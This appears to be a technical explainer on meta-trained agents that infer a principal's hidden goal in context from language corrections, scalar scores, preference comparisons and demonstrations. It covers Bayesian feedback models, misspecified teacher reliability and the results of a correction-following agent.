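# Language corrections, scores and preferences as goal signals that trained agents read in context

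## Learning a goal from feedback without retraining

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions, and training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine which action follows which observation. Developers usually set the goal during training too, by rewarding the agent for doing one thing until it does so reliably. They can instead train the agent to work out the goal afterwards. A person, called the principal, wants something that the agent cannot observe directly, and the agent infers it from the principal's reactions to its attempts. When the agent changes its behaviour only because of what it has just observed, without changing its weights, this is called in-context adaptation.

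In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. The agent receives the instruction "Move green triangle to green square", but it cannot see through closed doors, so it does not know where to start. If it enters the wrong room, it receives the phrase "enter the blue room" after the attempt and goes there on the next one. No training takes place between the attempts. The failed attempt and the phrase are added to the network's input, and earlier training has prepared the network to act differently on such an input. The feedback came from a scripted teacher, not a person.

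Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use widely to tune language models, instead builds human judgements into the agent's weights, where they affect everything the agent does later. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. People judge samples of behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict how good they would find any given behaviour. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) then optimises the agent against that model.

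Learning from feedback in context and training on it differ in when the system uses the feedback, and the wording of the feedback can be identical. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch, all with fixed weights. If the developers later fine-tune the model on the successful and failed runs, the same error messages contribute to a permanent change. Without fine-tuning, the agent loses whatever it has worked out about one principal's goal once the history containing it is gone.

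### The hidden-goal objective

At the start of each training episode, the training program draws a goal $g$ from a distribution $p(g)$ and keeps it from the agent. The agent then makes one or more attempts, and a teacher who knows $g$ gives feedback on them. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$: everything it has observed, done and received as feedback since the episode began. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after that history, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A reward $R_g(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ in situation $s$ serves the hidden goal. Training looks for the weights that maximise

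$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,g}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_g(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the average reward over goals, with the sum running across all the attempts in an episode.

Meta-training trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. In the inner loop, within one episode, the history grows and the agent's behaviour changes while $\theta$ stays fixed. In the outer loop, across many thousands of episodes, a training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that the inner loop works better. The outer loop uses the reward $R_g$, so developers need to know the goals they train on, but a deployed agent needs only the history.

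Nothing in the formula mentions beliefs, yet a policy that maximises $J$ has to behave as if it had them. Take one particular history $h$. Several goals could have led to it, and across training each goal turns up together with $h$ in proportion to $p(g)\,P(h\mid g)$. By Bayes' rule that is proportional to $p(g\mid h)$, the probability of the goal given the history. The agent's own past choices cannot favour one goal over another in this calculation, because the agent never saw $g$ when it made them. What shifts the weights is the feedback, plus anything else in the scene that depends on the goal. The best action after $h$ is therefore

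$$a^*(h)=\arg\max_a \sum_g p(g\mid h)\,Q_g(h,a),$$

where $Q_g(h,a)$ is the reward still to come if the goal is $g$, the agent takes action $a$, and it then continues as well as its growing history allows. Since $Q_g$ includes later attempts, an action that fails now can still be the right choice if it narrows down the goal. How far one piece of feedback moves $p(g\mid h)$ depends on the feedback model, the agent's assumption, explicit or learned, about how a goal produces feedback.

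*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent in a room with four boxes of different colours. One box is the target, and the agent earns reward only near it. In a simplified version, each attempt visits one box and an episode has four attempts. An agent that always goes to the red box succeeds once per episode on average. An agent that rules out each wrong box and stays with the right one succeeds between one and four times, depending on luck, and averages 2.5. If a teacher names the right box after a first miss, and the agent can use the name, the average rises to 3.25. The outer loop therefore favours the second agent over the first, and the third over the second where such a teacher exists, even though the network isn't explicitly programmed to keep track of boxes.

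Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that possible goals already occur in the proportions Bayes' rule prescribes among the episodes that share a given history. Ordinary fitting to those samples is therefore enough, and the network can skip the usually intractable Bayesian calculation. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using prediction and gambling tasks small enough to compare with the exact solution. The trained networks behaved like the Bayesian agents, and the internal states of each could be used to approximately simulate the other's.

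For sequence prediction, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the guarantee requires a sufficiently expressive network and meta-training that converges fully. The guarantee also covers only histories that occur in training, because other histories contribute nothing to the objective $J$. It therefore doesn't establish how the agent will respond to a kind of feedback or teacher it has not encountered.

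### RL² and its supervised version

The idea goes back to two papers from November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) treated learning a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reinforcement learning problem, hence the name. Their agent was a recurrent network, which has an internal state that carries over from step to step. At each step it received the new situation, its last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an attempt. The internal state persisted across attempts at the same task and reset to zero when the task changed. The objective summed reward over all the attempts, which encouraged early exploration. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed nearly the same design in parallel in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

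Both groups tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent collected 83.5 units of reward on average, against 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical strategy that is optimal under closely related assumptions. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins strategy directly, it matched that strategy's performance, so the outer loop had failed to find weights that the network could have used. Full convergence is therefore a restrictive condition even on toy problems.

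When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input and left everything else in place, performance dropped to chance. The agent therefore needed the feedback to adapt, as the theory requires. In RL², that feedback is the reward itself. Co-Reyes and colleagues used a sentence in place of the reward, and for that reason compared their model to these recurrent learners.

RL² has to discover good behaviour by trial and error in the outer loop, which is slow. Lee and colleagues replaced this with supervised learning, that is, training on examples with known answers. For each training task they assembled a set $D$ of recorded interactions, picked a situation $s_{\text{query}}$, and looked up the optimal action $a^\star$ there. Their decision-pretrained transformer $M_\theta$ (a transformer is the type of network behind language models) learns to predict that action from every partial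 record $D_j$, consisting of the first $j$ interactions:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{j}\log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\,D_j\big)\Big].$$

When the record is short, several actions could still be optimal, and the network spreads its prediction over them. An agent that samples from the prediction therefore explores at first, then explores less as the record grows. Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, this is equivalent to posterior sampling, a strategy that draws one task at random from the current beliefs and acts as though it were the true one. The proof requires a network that fits its training distribution exactly and a small modification that lets the network see the actions it has already taken in the current attempt. Without this modification, an agent could start towards the blue box and switch goals halfway.

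In a dark 10-by-10 room with a hidden goal square, the transformer earned an average return of 61.5 on goals absent from training. The record it worked from came from random wandering, which earned an average return of 1.1.

Posterior sampling is not quite optimal for $J$, because it only takes actions that would be optimal under some goal. Opening a cupboard just to look inside, or asking a question, may not be optimal under any goal, in which case it never appears among the training labels. The method also needs optimal actions for every training task, although Lee and colleagues found that actions from another trained agent work only slightly worse.

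Neither version depends on rewards in the context. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) kept the supervised objective but replaced the rewards in the record with comparisons, so the agent had to infer the task from which of two actions or attempts was better. The RL² approach now works with pretrained language models. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on five games including Wordle and Minesweeper. The model had three attempts at each puzzle, and its reward was the number of successes. On two games it had never seen, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, it matched OpenAI's much stronger general model GPT-5.2 and clearly beat the same kind of model trained with standard reinforcement learning. The feedback came from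 the game rather than from a principal, but learning from a principal needs the same mechanism.

### Why the goal changes between training episodes

Varying the goal takes effort, and the main safety argument for it concerns proxy goals, which earn reward in training but differ from the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the basic precondition for this failure, which is that some proxy correlates with the intended objective during training but diverges from it later. An agent can then pursue the wrong goal while remaining fully competent.

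*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, using the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" does almost as well as "go to the cheese". If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals lead to different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of training mazes, a mouse that goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, so the corner-seeking mouse counts as trained if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

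When the goal itself varies, as with the four boxes, "go to the red box" fails in three quarters of the episodes, and so does every other fixed choice of box. Only a policy that reads the feedback comes within a small $\varepsilon$ of full reward. This is an inference from the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different remedy, which keeps the goal fixed and has an adversary search for the mazes where the agent falls furthest short. The inference seems sound, but it covers only what varies in training. If every training goal is a box, the agent may treat later feedback as if it were always about boxes. A fixed rule for reading feedback, such as "go to the last colour mentioned", can also earn full reward under every training goal and still be wrong.

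The argument collapses if something other than feedback gives the goal away. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied this failure in supervised meta-learning. One of their examples is a network that should estimate how far an object has turned from its standard position, given a few labelled pictures of that object. With few objects in training, the network can recognise each one and memorise its standard position. It then ignores the labelled pictures, scores well in training, and cannot handle a new object. In their experiments standard methods sometimes did little better than chance on new tasks for this reason. Carried over to feedback $F$ and a scene $x$, their definition of complete memorisation reads

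$$I(a;\,F \mid x,\theta)=0,$$

meaning that once the scene and the weights are known, the feedback carries no information about what the agent will do.

If the target box always stood nearest the window, an agent could earn full reward without learning to use the feedback. According to Yin and colleagues, shuffling labels or leaving out goal information can prevent this. For cases where neither is possible, they add a penalty on how much task information the weights can store. Co-Reyes and colleagues placed the object and its destination in random rooms, added decoys, and kept only the door colours constant across tasks. The instruction revealed part of the goal, which does no harm as long as the rest stays hidden. Wang and colleagues' test is useful in any such set-up. It removes the feedback, and if performance holds, the agent is getting the goal from another source.

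### Four kinds of signal

Feedback can reach the agent in several forms, and they ask different things of the teacher. The table gives the minimum for each.

| Signal | Definition | What the teacher must know | What the teacher must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language correction | A phrase or sentence saying how the last behaviour should change | What went wrong, or what should come next | Watch an attempt and put the change into words |
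| Scalar feedback | A number, or a yes or no, that rates one attempt or action | How good the attempt was, on a reasonably steady scale | Watch an attempt and rate it |
| Preference comparison | A statement that one of two attempts or actions is better | Which of the two serves the goal better; no scale is necessary | Watch both and pick one |
| Demonstration | An example of the wanted behaviour, performed by someone else | The goal and a way to reach it | Carry out the task where the agent can observe it |

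Scalar feedback and preference comparisons are both evaluative, meaning that they assess behaviour without specifying what to do instead. Metz and colleagues class corrections and demonstrations as instructive. They note that a correction refers to something the agent has just done, whereas a demonstration is independent of the agent's behaviour and usually covers a whole task. Co-Reyes and colleagues chose language largely because it lets a person correct a robot's grip, for example, without being able to operate the robot.

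Demonstrations also change what the agent has to learn about its data, because when a demonstrator knows the goal, their actions are evidence about it even before any reward arrives. This breaks an assumption behind the equivalence that Lee and colleagues proved, which requires that whoever produced the recorded actions knew no more about the task than the record contains. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert actions into the training records, the agent learned a noticeably different strategy that performed better on records with many expert actions.

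Teachers in experiments often have much more information than the minimum in the table. Co-Reyes and colleagues' script, for example, holds the full list of steps for each task and returns the first one the agent missed. A person watching the same attempt might know only that the triangle is still in the wrong place.

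## How a piece of feedback narrows down the goal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for most of the feedback that people give to robots. They treat each signal as a choice among several options, and assume that the better an option serves the person's goal, the more likely the person is to pick it. They intended the model for robots that calculate with it explicitly. For a meta-trained agent, the same calculation gives the beliefs $p(g\mid h)$ that its behaviour has to reflect.

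### Feedback as a choice among options

The choice set $C$ contains everything the person could have done or said. The grounding $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour of the agent, because a reward function can rate a walk through a building but cannot rate a sentence. Write $r_g(\psi(c))$ for the reward, under goal $g$, of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, averaged if $c$ fits several behaviours. The probability that the person picks $c$ is then

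$$P(c\mid g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_g(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r_g(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the one that assumes the least. Among all distributions with the same average shortfall from the best option, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing about how the person chooses beyond that average.

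| Signal | What the person chooses from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every course of action they could have shown | That course of action |
| Language correction | The phrases they could have used | The behaviours that fit the phrase, all equally likely |
| Preference comparison | The two attempts | The attempt they prefer |
| Scalar feedback, as +1 or −1 | The two scores | For +1, what the agent did; for −1, what the person had expected it to do |

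(Jeon and colleagues use "correction" for a push on a robot's arm, which they ground in the planned path, bent smoothly towards the new position. Phrases come under their heading of language.)

The entry for scores reflects studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how it did compared with what they expected. A +1 after a poor attempt may therefore mean only that the person had expected worse.

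The options the person did not choose also carry information, especially in language. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning. The formula accounts for it by including the unused instruction in its denominator.

Bayes' rule then updates the belief about the goal: $P(g\mid c)\propto P(c\mid g)\,P(g)$. If several signals are independent once the goal is fixed, the agent multiplies their probabilities, each with its own choice set and $\beta$. Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of signal to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, the robot can infer something about how bad its plan was.

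### Eight rooms and three bits

Suppose that the principal wants the agent to reach one of eight rooms, four upstairs and four downstairs, and that all eight are equally likely. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely goals takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so the agent is missing 3 bits. A signal supplies on average

$$I(g;c)=H(g)-\mathbb{E}_c\big[H(g\mid c)\big]$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy, the number of bits still missing. The table assumes a teacher who knows the room and never makes a mistake.

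| Feedback | What remains possible | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the room | 1 room | 3 bits |
| A demonstration that stops in a corridor serving two rooms | 2 rooms | 2 bits, plus a route |
| "It's upstairs" | 4 rooms | 1 bit |
| A comparison of a search upstairs with a search downstairs | 4 rooms | 1 bit |
| "Right" or "wrong" after a visit to one room | 1 room or 7 rooms | 0.54 bits |
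| A comparison of visits to two single rooms | 7 rooms, one twice as likely as each of the others | 0.25 bits |

The 0.54 bits are an average over two possible answers. One time in eight the answer is "right", which identifies the room and gives all 3 bits. The other seven times it is "wrong", which rules out one room and gives $\log_2(8/7)$, or 0.19 bits. An agent that gets only this feedback needs 4.5 visits on average to reach the right room.

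The two comparisons differ only in what the agent did beforehand. If it visited two single rooms, there is a three in four chance that both were wrong, in which case the teacher can only pick at random. If it searched one floor in each attempt, the teacher's choice is as informative as naming the correct floor. How much the agent can learn from evaluative feedback therefore depends on its attempts. A teacher who speaks or demonstrates can supply information that the attempts did not reveal.

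The 2 bits measure only uncertainty about the goal, so they don't include the route shown in the demonstration. The route helps a lot if the agent cannot find its own way to the goal, and otherwise it doesn't help.

Scores can give an agent more information than "right" or "wrong" if it knows the scale. Suppose the eight rooms lie along one corridor, and the score is the distance in doors from the visited room to the right one. A visit to the first room then identifies the right room. A visit to the fourth gives 2.25 bits, since most distances fit a room on either side. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people compare two attempts by setting a slider to show how much better one is. A plain choice between the two gives at most one bit, whereas a slider with 21 positions could give up to 4.4. Wilde and colleagues proved that, if people place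 the slider without error, the worst-case error in the inferred reward is never larger than with plain choices. Because real people make errors, the paper's model adds random noise to the slider's position.

Weak signals lose a larger share of their information to mistakes than strong ones do. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the name of a room still gives 2.25 of its 3 bits, but the "right or wrong" answer drops from 0.54 bits to 0.25.

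In the exponential model, a person comparing two attempts makes fewer errors when the difference in reward is larger. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and one attempt is better by one unit of reward under the first goal while the other is better by one unit under the second. With $\beta=1$, the person picks the better attempt with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%, and the comparison gives only 0.16 bits of information about the goal.

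The most informative kind of signal therefore depends on the person. The enormous choice set behind a demonstration is an advantage, but it becomes a weakness when the demonstrator acts almost at random, because most of the things they might do reveal little about the goal. A well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that comparisons are more informative at low $\beta$ and demonstrations at high $\beta$, even when $\beta$ is the same for both. The best choice also depends on what the agent already knows. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, it was better to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

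### Misjudging the teacher

Go back to the two goals, and suppose that the person slips and picks the worse attempt. An agent that knows $\beta=1$ lowers its belief in the true goal from 50% to 27%. An agent that assumes $\beta=5$ expects such slips less than 1% of the time. It lowers its belief to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5}}\approx 0.7\%.$$

One later comparison in the other direction brings both agents back to 50%, so the overconfident agent can recover if it keeps asking. The trouble is that it sees no reason to. Suppose that each agent stops asking once it is 99% sure:

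- The agent that assumes $\beta=5$ stops after a single comparison and pursues the wrong goal 27% of the time.
- The agent with the correct $\beta$ waits until one goal is five comparisons ahead. That takes about 11 comparisons on average, and it is then wrong 0.7% of the time.
- An agent that assumes $\beta=0.2$, which is off by the same factor in the other direction, waits for a lead of 23, or about 50 comparisons. It wastes the person's time but almost never gets the goal wrong.

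Ghosal and colleagues proved results that explain this asymmetry. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones whatever $\beta$ the agent assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They therefore advise erring toward a low $\beta$ when there is no good estimate.

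A better option is to measure $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and seeing how well their feedback serves it. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, 20 pieces of this feedback were enough for a large improvement over the default of $\beta=1$ when the simulated person was very unreliable. Measuring $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism about outcomes. A study with seven volunteers gave similar results. When they gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, a fitted $\beta$ improved what the robot learned. They answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the default did no harm there.

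With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ matters much less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who infers a reward function from knowing exactly how someone behaves in every situation. They proved that a wrong $\beta$ then only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so the ranking of all courses of action stays the same. An agent that adapts in context can't rely on this result, since it may have to act after three or four pieces of feedback. The constant also matters when the agent combines signals. If it gives comparisons from one source five times their proper weight, one mistaken comparison from that source cancels five correct ones from a source it weights properly.

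Skalse and Abate also proved that if the person's choices depart from the exponential formula in any way other than the value of $\beta$, the observer can no longer be sure of ranking all courses of action correctly. It can still find the best one as long as the person takes the best actions most often. It loses even this ability if it is wrong about how the environment responds to actions or how heavily the person discounts later rewards.

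Such an error can arise when a person is short-sighted. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward and misses a larger one further off. An observer who assumes the person only makes random mistakes concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. Across the paper's simulations, the wrong assumption about the person harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies assumptions under which every improvement to the human model makes the inferred reward more accurate.

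The agent can also be wrong about what options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In most of Freedman and colleagues' randomly generated cases, this kind of error did not change what the robot did. In the worst cases, the person's choice looked like the worst one available for their true goal, and the robot moved towards the opposite goal. An agent can notice the error only when the person does something it thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

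### What unlimited data leaves open

An agent may be unable to identify the goal even with a correct feedback model and unlimited feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined. In their analysis, the goal is a complete reward function, which assigns a number to every possible step, so the agent has far more to learn than one room out of eight.

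Flawless demonstrations reveal which actions are best in each situation and nothing more. If someone always walks to the blue room, the agent cannot tell whether they would prefer the green room or the red one when the blue room is locked. A demonstrator who makes mistakes according to the exponential formula reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how costly they consider it. Part of the reward function still remains hidden, since nobody's behaviour changes when $R$ becomes

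$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here the action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$ gives an arbitrary number to each situation. This change is called potential shaping. It might add a bonus when the agent steps into a corridor and subtract it when the agent steps out. Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the change doesn't favor any course of action over another. Demonstrations also cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in how they spread an action's reward across its chance outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

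How much comparisons reveal about the goal depends on whether the person ever makes mistakes. Suppose they always prefer blue to green and green to red, and the agent can either walk to the green room or take a faulty lift that goes to the blue room or the red room with equal probability. If blue, green and red are worth 3, 2 and 0, the green room is better, because the lift is worth 1.5 on average. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, the lift is better. A person who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, because comparing the rooms reveals only the order of preference.

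How often the person makes mistakes reveals the size of the reward gap between green and red. With $\beta=1$, the person prefers green to red 88% of the time if the gap is 2, and 73% of the time if it is 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that endless noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of everything that can happen. Comparisons or exact scores of complete attempts alone leave a restricted form of potential shaping undetermined. But the result for comparisons requires the errors to follow the formula exactly and the same pairs to come up repeatedly, conditions that no principal will meet within one episode.

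Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent only needs to find the best course of action in the environment where it received the feedback. Most of these kinds of data are enough for that. The main exception is error-free comparisons in an environment where outcomes depend partly on chance, as with the lift. But if the agent applies what it learned in a new environment where actions have different consequences, the data may place no constraint on the reward that matters there. Skalse and Abate showed that this can happen even when the two environments are nearly the same. An agent that infers a goal and pursues it within one episode avoids most of this risk, unless its surroundings change partway through.

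One kind of feedback can settle questions about the goal that another leaves open, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar questions open in a fixed environment. They expect feedback gathered in several environments to narrow down the goal further.

### Conditions for learning from language

It is hard to write down the probability of every sentence a teacher might say. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, avoid the need for it. Their agent never sees a reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each a description of the task, and uses language feedback to rule them out. They prove that it can learn to act well under three conditions:

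- **The truth is among the hypotheses.** The agent must also know how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true.
- **The agent can interpret the feedback.** It needs a check $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that returns 0 if feedback $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$, and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not.
- **The feedback is unbiased.** On average, the true hypothesis $\eta^*$ fits the feedback at least as well as any other:

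$$\eta^*\in\arg\min_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,O,\eta)\big]\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The last condition allows for occasional mistakes. A teacher who names a random wrong room 10% of the time still names the right one more often than any other. But the condition rules out a teacher who calls a teal door "blue" in a building that also has a blue door, because every correction then fits the blue room. Further corrections make the agent more certain of the wrong goal.

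Xu and colleagues also show how much faster learning becomes as feedback grows more specific. Their example is a chain of reasoning steps, but a hidden sequence of rooms works the same way. Suppose the agent has to make three stops in the right order, each in one of eight rooms, and rooms can repeat. There are then $8^3=512$ possible sequences. If the teacher only confirms or rejects whole sequences, the agent may have to try nearly all of them. If the teacher points out the first wrong stop, the agent can work out one stop at a time, in roughly 24 attempts at most. If the teacher also names the correct room for that stop, about three attempts are enough, and if the teacher shows the whole sequence, one attempt is enough. For $L$ steps with $S$ options each, the number of attempts grows as $S^L$, $SL$ and $L$ for the first three kinds of feedback and stays constant for the fourth.

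The measure behind these figures is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt can still surprise an agent that has learned from the feedback on all the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues proved that, by this measure, learning from language is never harder than learning from reward if the feedback lets the agent distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. The measure can overstate the difficulty. If a teacher only names the best action, the agent has all the information it needs, but the measure is infinite because most rewards remain unknown.

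These guarantees hold for a specific algorithm, HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that the feedback has not ruled out. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. In a practical version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, generated the hypotheses and judged the actions. This version scored higher at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned its way to a single move each turn. Xu and colleagues leave open whether language models reliably come up with plausible hypotheses, so it remains an assumption that the true hypothesis is among them.

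### Where the feedback model comes from

Jeon and colleagues, in their update, and Skalse and colleagues, in their account of what can be learned from data, both assume that the agent knows how goals produce feedback. Ghosal and colleagues estimate one number in their model of that process and take the rest as given. Xu and colleagues assume less, but someone still has to supply the check for consistency.

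Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone how a person's actions relate to their goals. Someone who wants $R$ and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, $-R$, and always does what serves $-R$ worst. In the rooms example, "enter the blue room" could come from a helpful teacher who wants the agent there or from a contrary one who wants it anywhere else. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because these two are about equally complex. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.

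Meta-training avoids this problem because the training program has access to the goal, so an agent that misreads the feedback loses reward. Over many episodes, the agent therefore learns the link between goals and feedback, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer never sees. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that such learners pick up regularities by training over many tasks, so nobody has to write the link down. The agent's implicit $\beta$, choice sets and groundings are therefore those of its training teachers, even if its later principal differs from them.

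If the scripted teacher used in training never errs, training favors treating $\beta$ as infinite, which means assuming that every comparison is correct. One mistaken comparison from a real person then rules out the true goal. The next correct comparison contradicts the mistaken one, which never happened in training, so the training objective doesn't determine what the agent does.

Training with a variety of teachers can prepare an agent to judge how reliable a new one is. Suppose half the training teachers always answer correctly and the other half toss a coin. After one comparison between two equally likely goals, the agent should be 75% sure of the goal the teacher chose. If the same teacher then gives the opposite answer to the same question, the agent can tell that this teacher tosses a coin and should ignore its later answers. An agent that assumes a fixed reliability $\beta$ would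 give the third answer as much weight as the first.

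## Training agents to follow language corrections

Co-Reyes and colleagues meta-trained an agent to learn new tasks from a series of language corrections, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so. Their agent, the one in the six-room building, trained with up to five corrections per task. Most later work on robots has taken other approaches, such as using corrections to update the weights or treating each correction as a new instruction that replaces the last one.

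### Three modules and a training loop

The network has three modules. An instruction module turns the opening instruction into a vector, a list of numbers. A correction module does the same for each past attempt together with the correction that followed it. A policy module uses both results and the agent's current view to assign a probability to each action.

After attempts $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ and corrections $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the correction module's output is

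$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(\tau_j,c_j),$$

where $f$ is a small network that combines the words of a correction with a coarse record of the attempt. In the six-room building, this record keeps every 25th step of a 100-step attempt.

Averaging lets the same network take in any number of corrections, but it discards their order. The attempts can partly restore the order, because the attempt that led to "enter the purple room" may show the agent already carrying the triangle. Averaging also discards the number of repetitions, so five identical pairs give the same $z$ as one, whereas under Bayes' rule each independent repetition should make the agent more certain. This does no harm with a scripted teacher that never errs, but it could matter if a person gives the corrections and sometimes makes mistakes.

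Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts a training task. Its input holds the instruction and any earlier attempts and corrections on that task.
2. A script compares the attempt with the goal and returns a correction.
3. An expert policy labels every situation the agent reached with the action the expert would take there. Reinforcement learning has already trained this expert on the task's true reward.
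4. The agent tries again with the new attempt and correction in its input, until it solves the task or reaches the limit of five corrections.
5. After a round of all the training tasks, supervised learning retrains the network on everything collected so far.

The last step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^\star\mid s,\,L,\,\tau_{1:i},\,c_{1:i})\big],$$

where $a^\star$ is the expert's action in situation $s$ and $L$ is the instruction. Lee and colleagues later used nearly the same objective for their decision-pretrained transformer. Here, though, the situations come from the agent's own attempts, an idea from an earlier imitation method, DAgger. An expert would never walk into the wrong room, so recordings of the expert alone could not show the agent how to get out of one.

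The expert also knows where everything is, so it never opens a door just to look inside. The policy module has no memory within an attempt and sees only a seven-by-seven patch of floor around the agent. Little in this set-up would teach the agent to search the building systematically.

Training in the building took six rounds. In each round, the script produced five corrections for each of the 1,700 training tasks, for a total of 51,000 over the six rounds. A person producing one correction every ten seconds would have needed about 140 hours.

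### What five corrections achieved

Each task in the building has five subgoals: enter the object's room, pick up the object, leave the room, enter the room with the goal square, and go to the square. The score is the average fraction of subgoals completed. No test task had exactly the same five subgoals as a training task.

In the second experiment, a simulated gripper has to push one of three movable blocks to a target point, with five fixed blocks in the way. The score is the fraction of the initial distance to the target that the agent removes.

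| Test condition | No correction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms, full method | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Six rooms, objects absent from training | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Six rooms, only the latest correction kept | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Six rooms, no instruction | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
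| Six rooms, no record of past attempts | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Block pushing, full method | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

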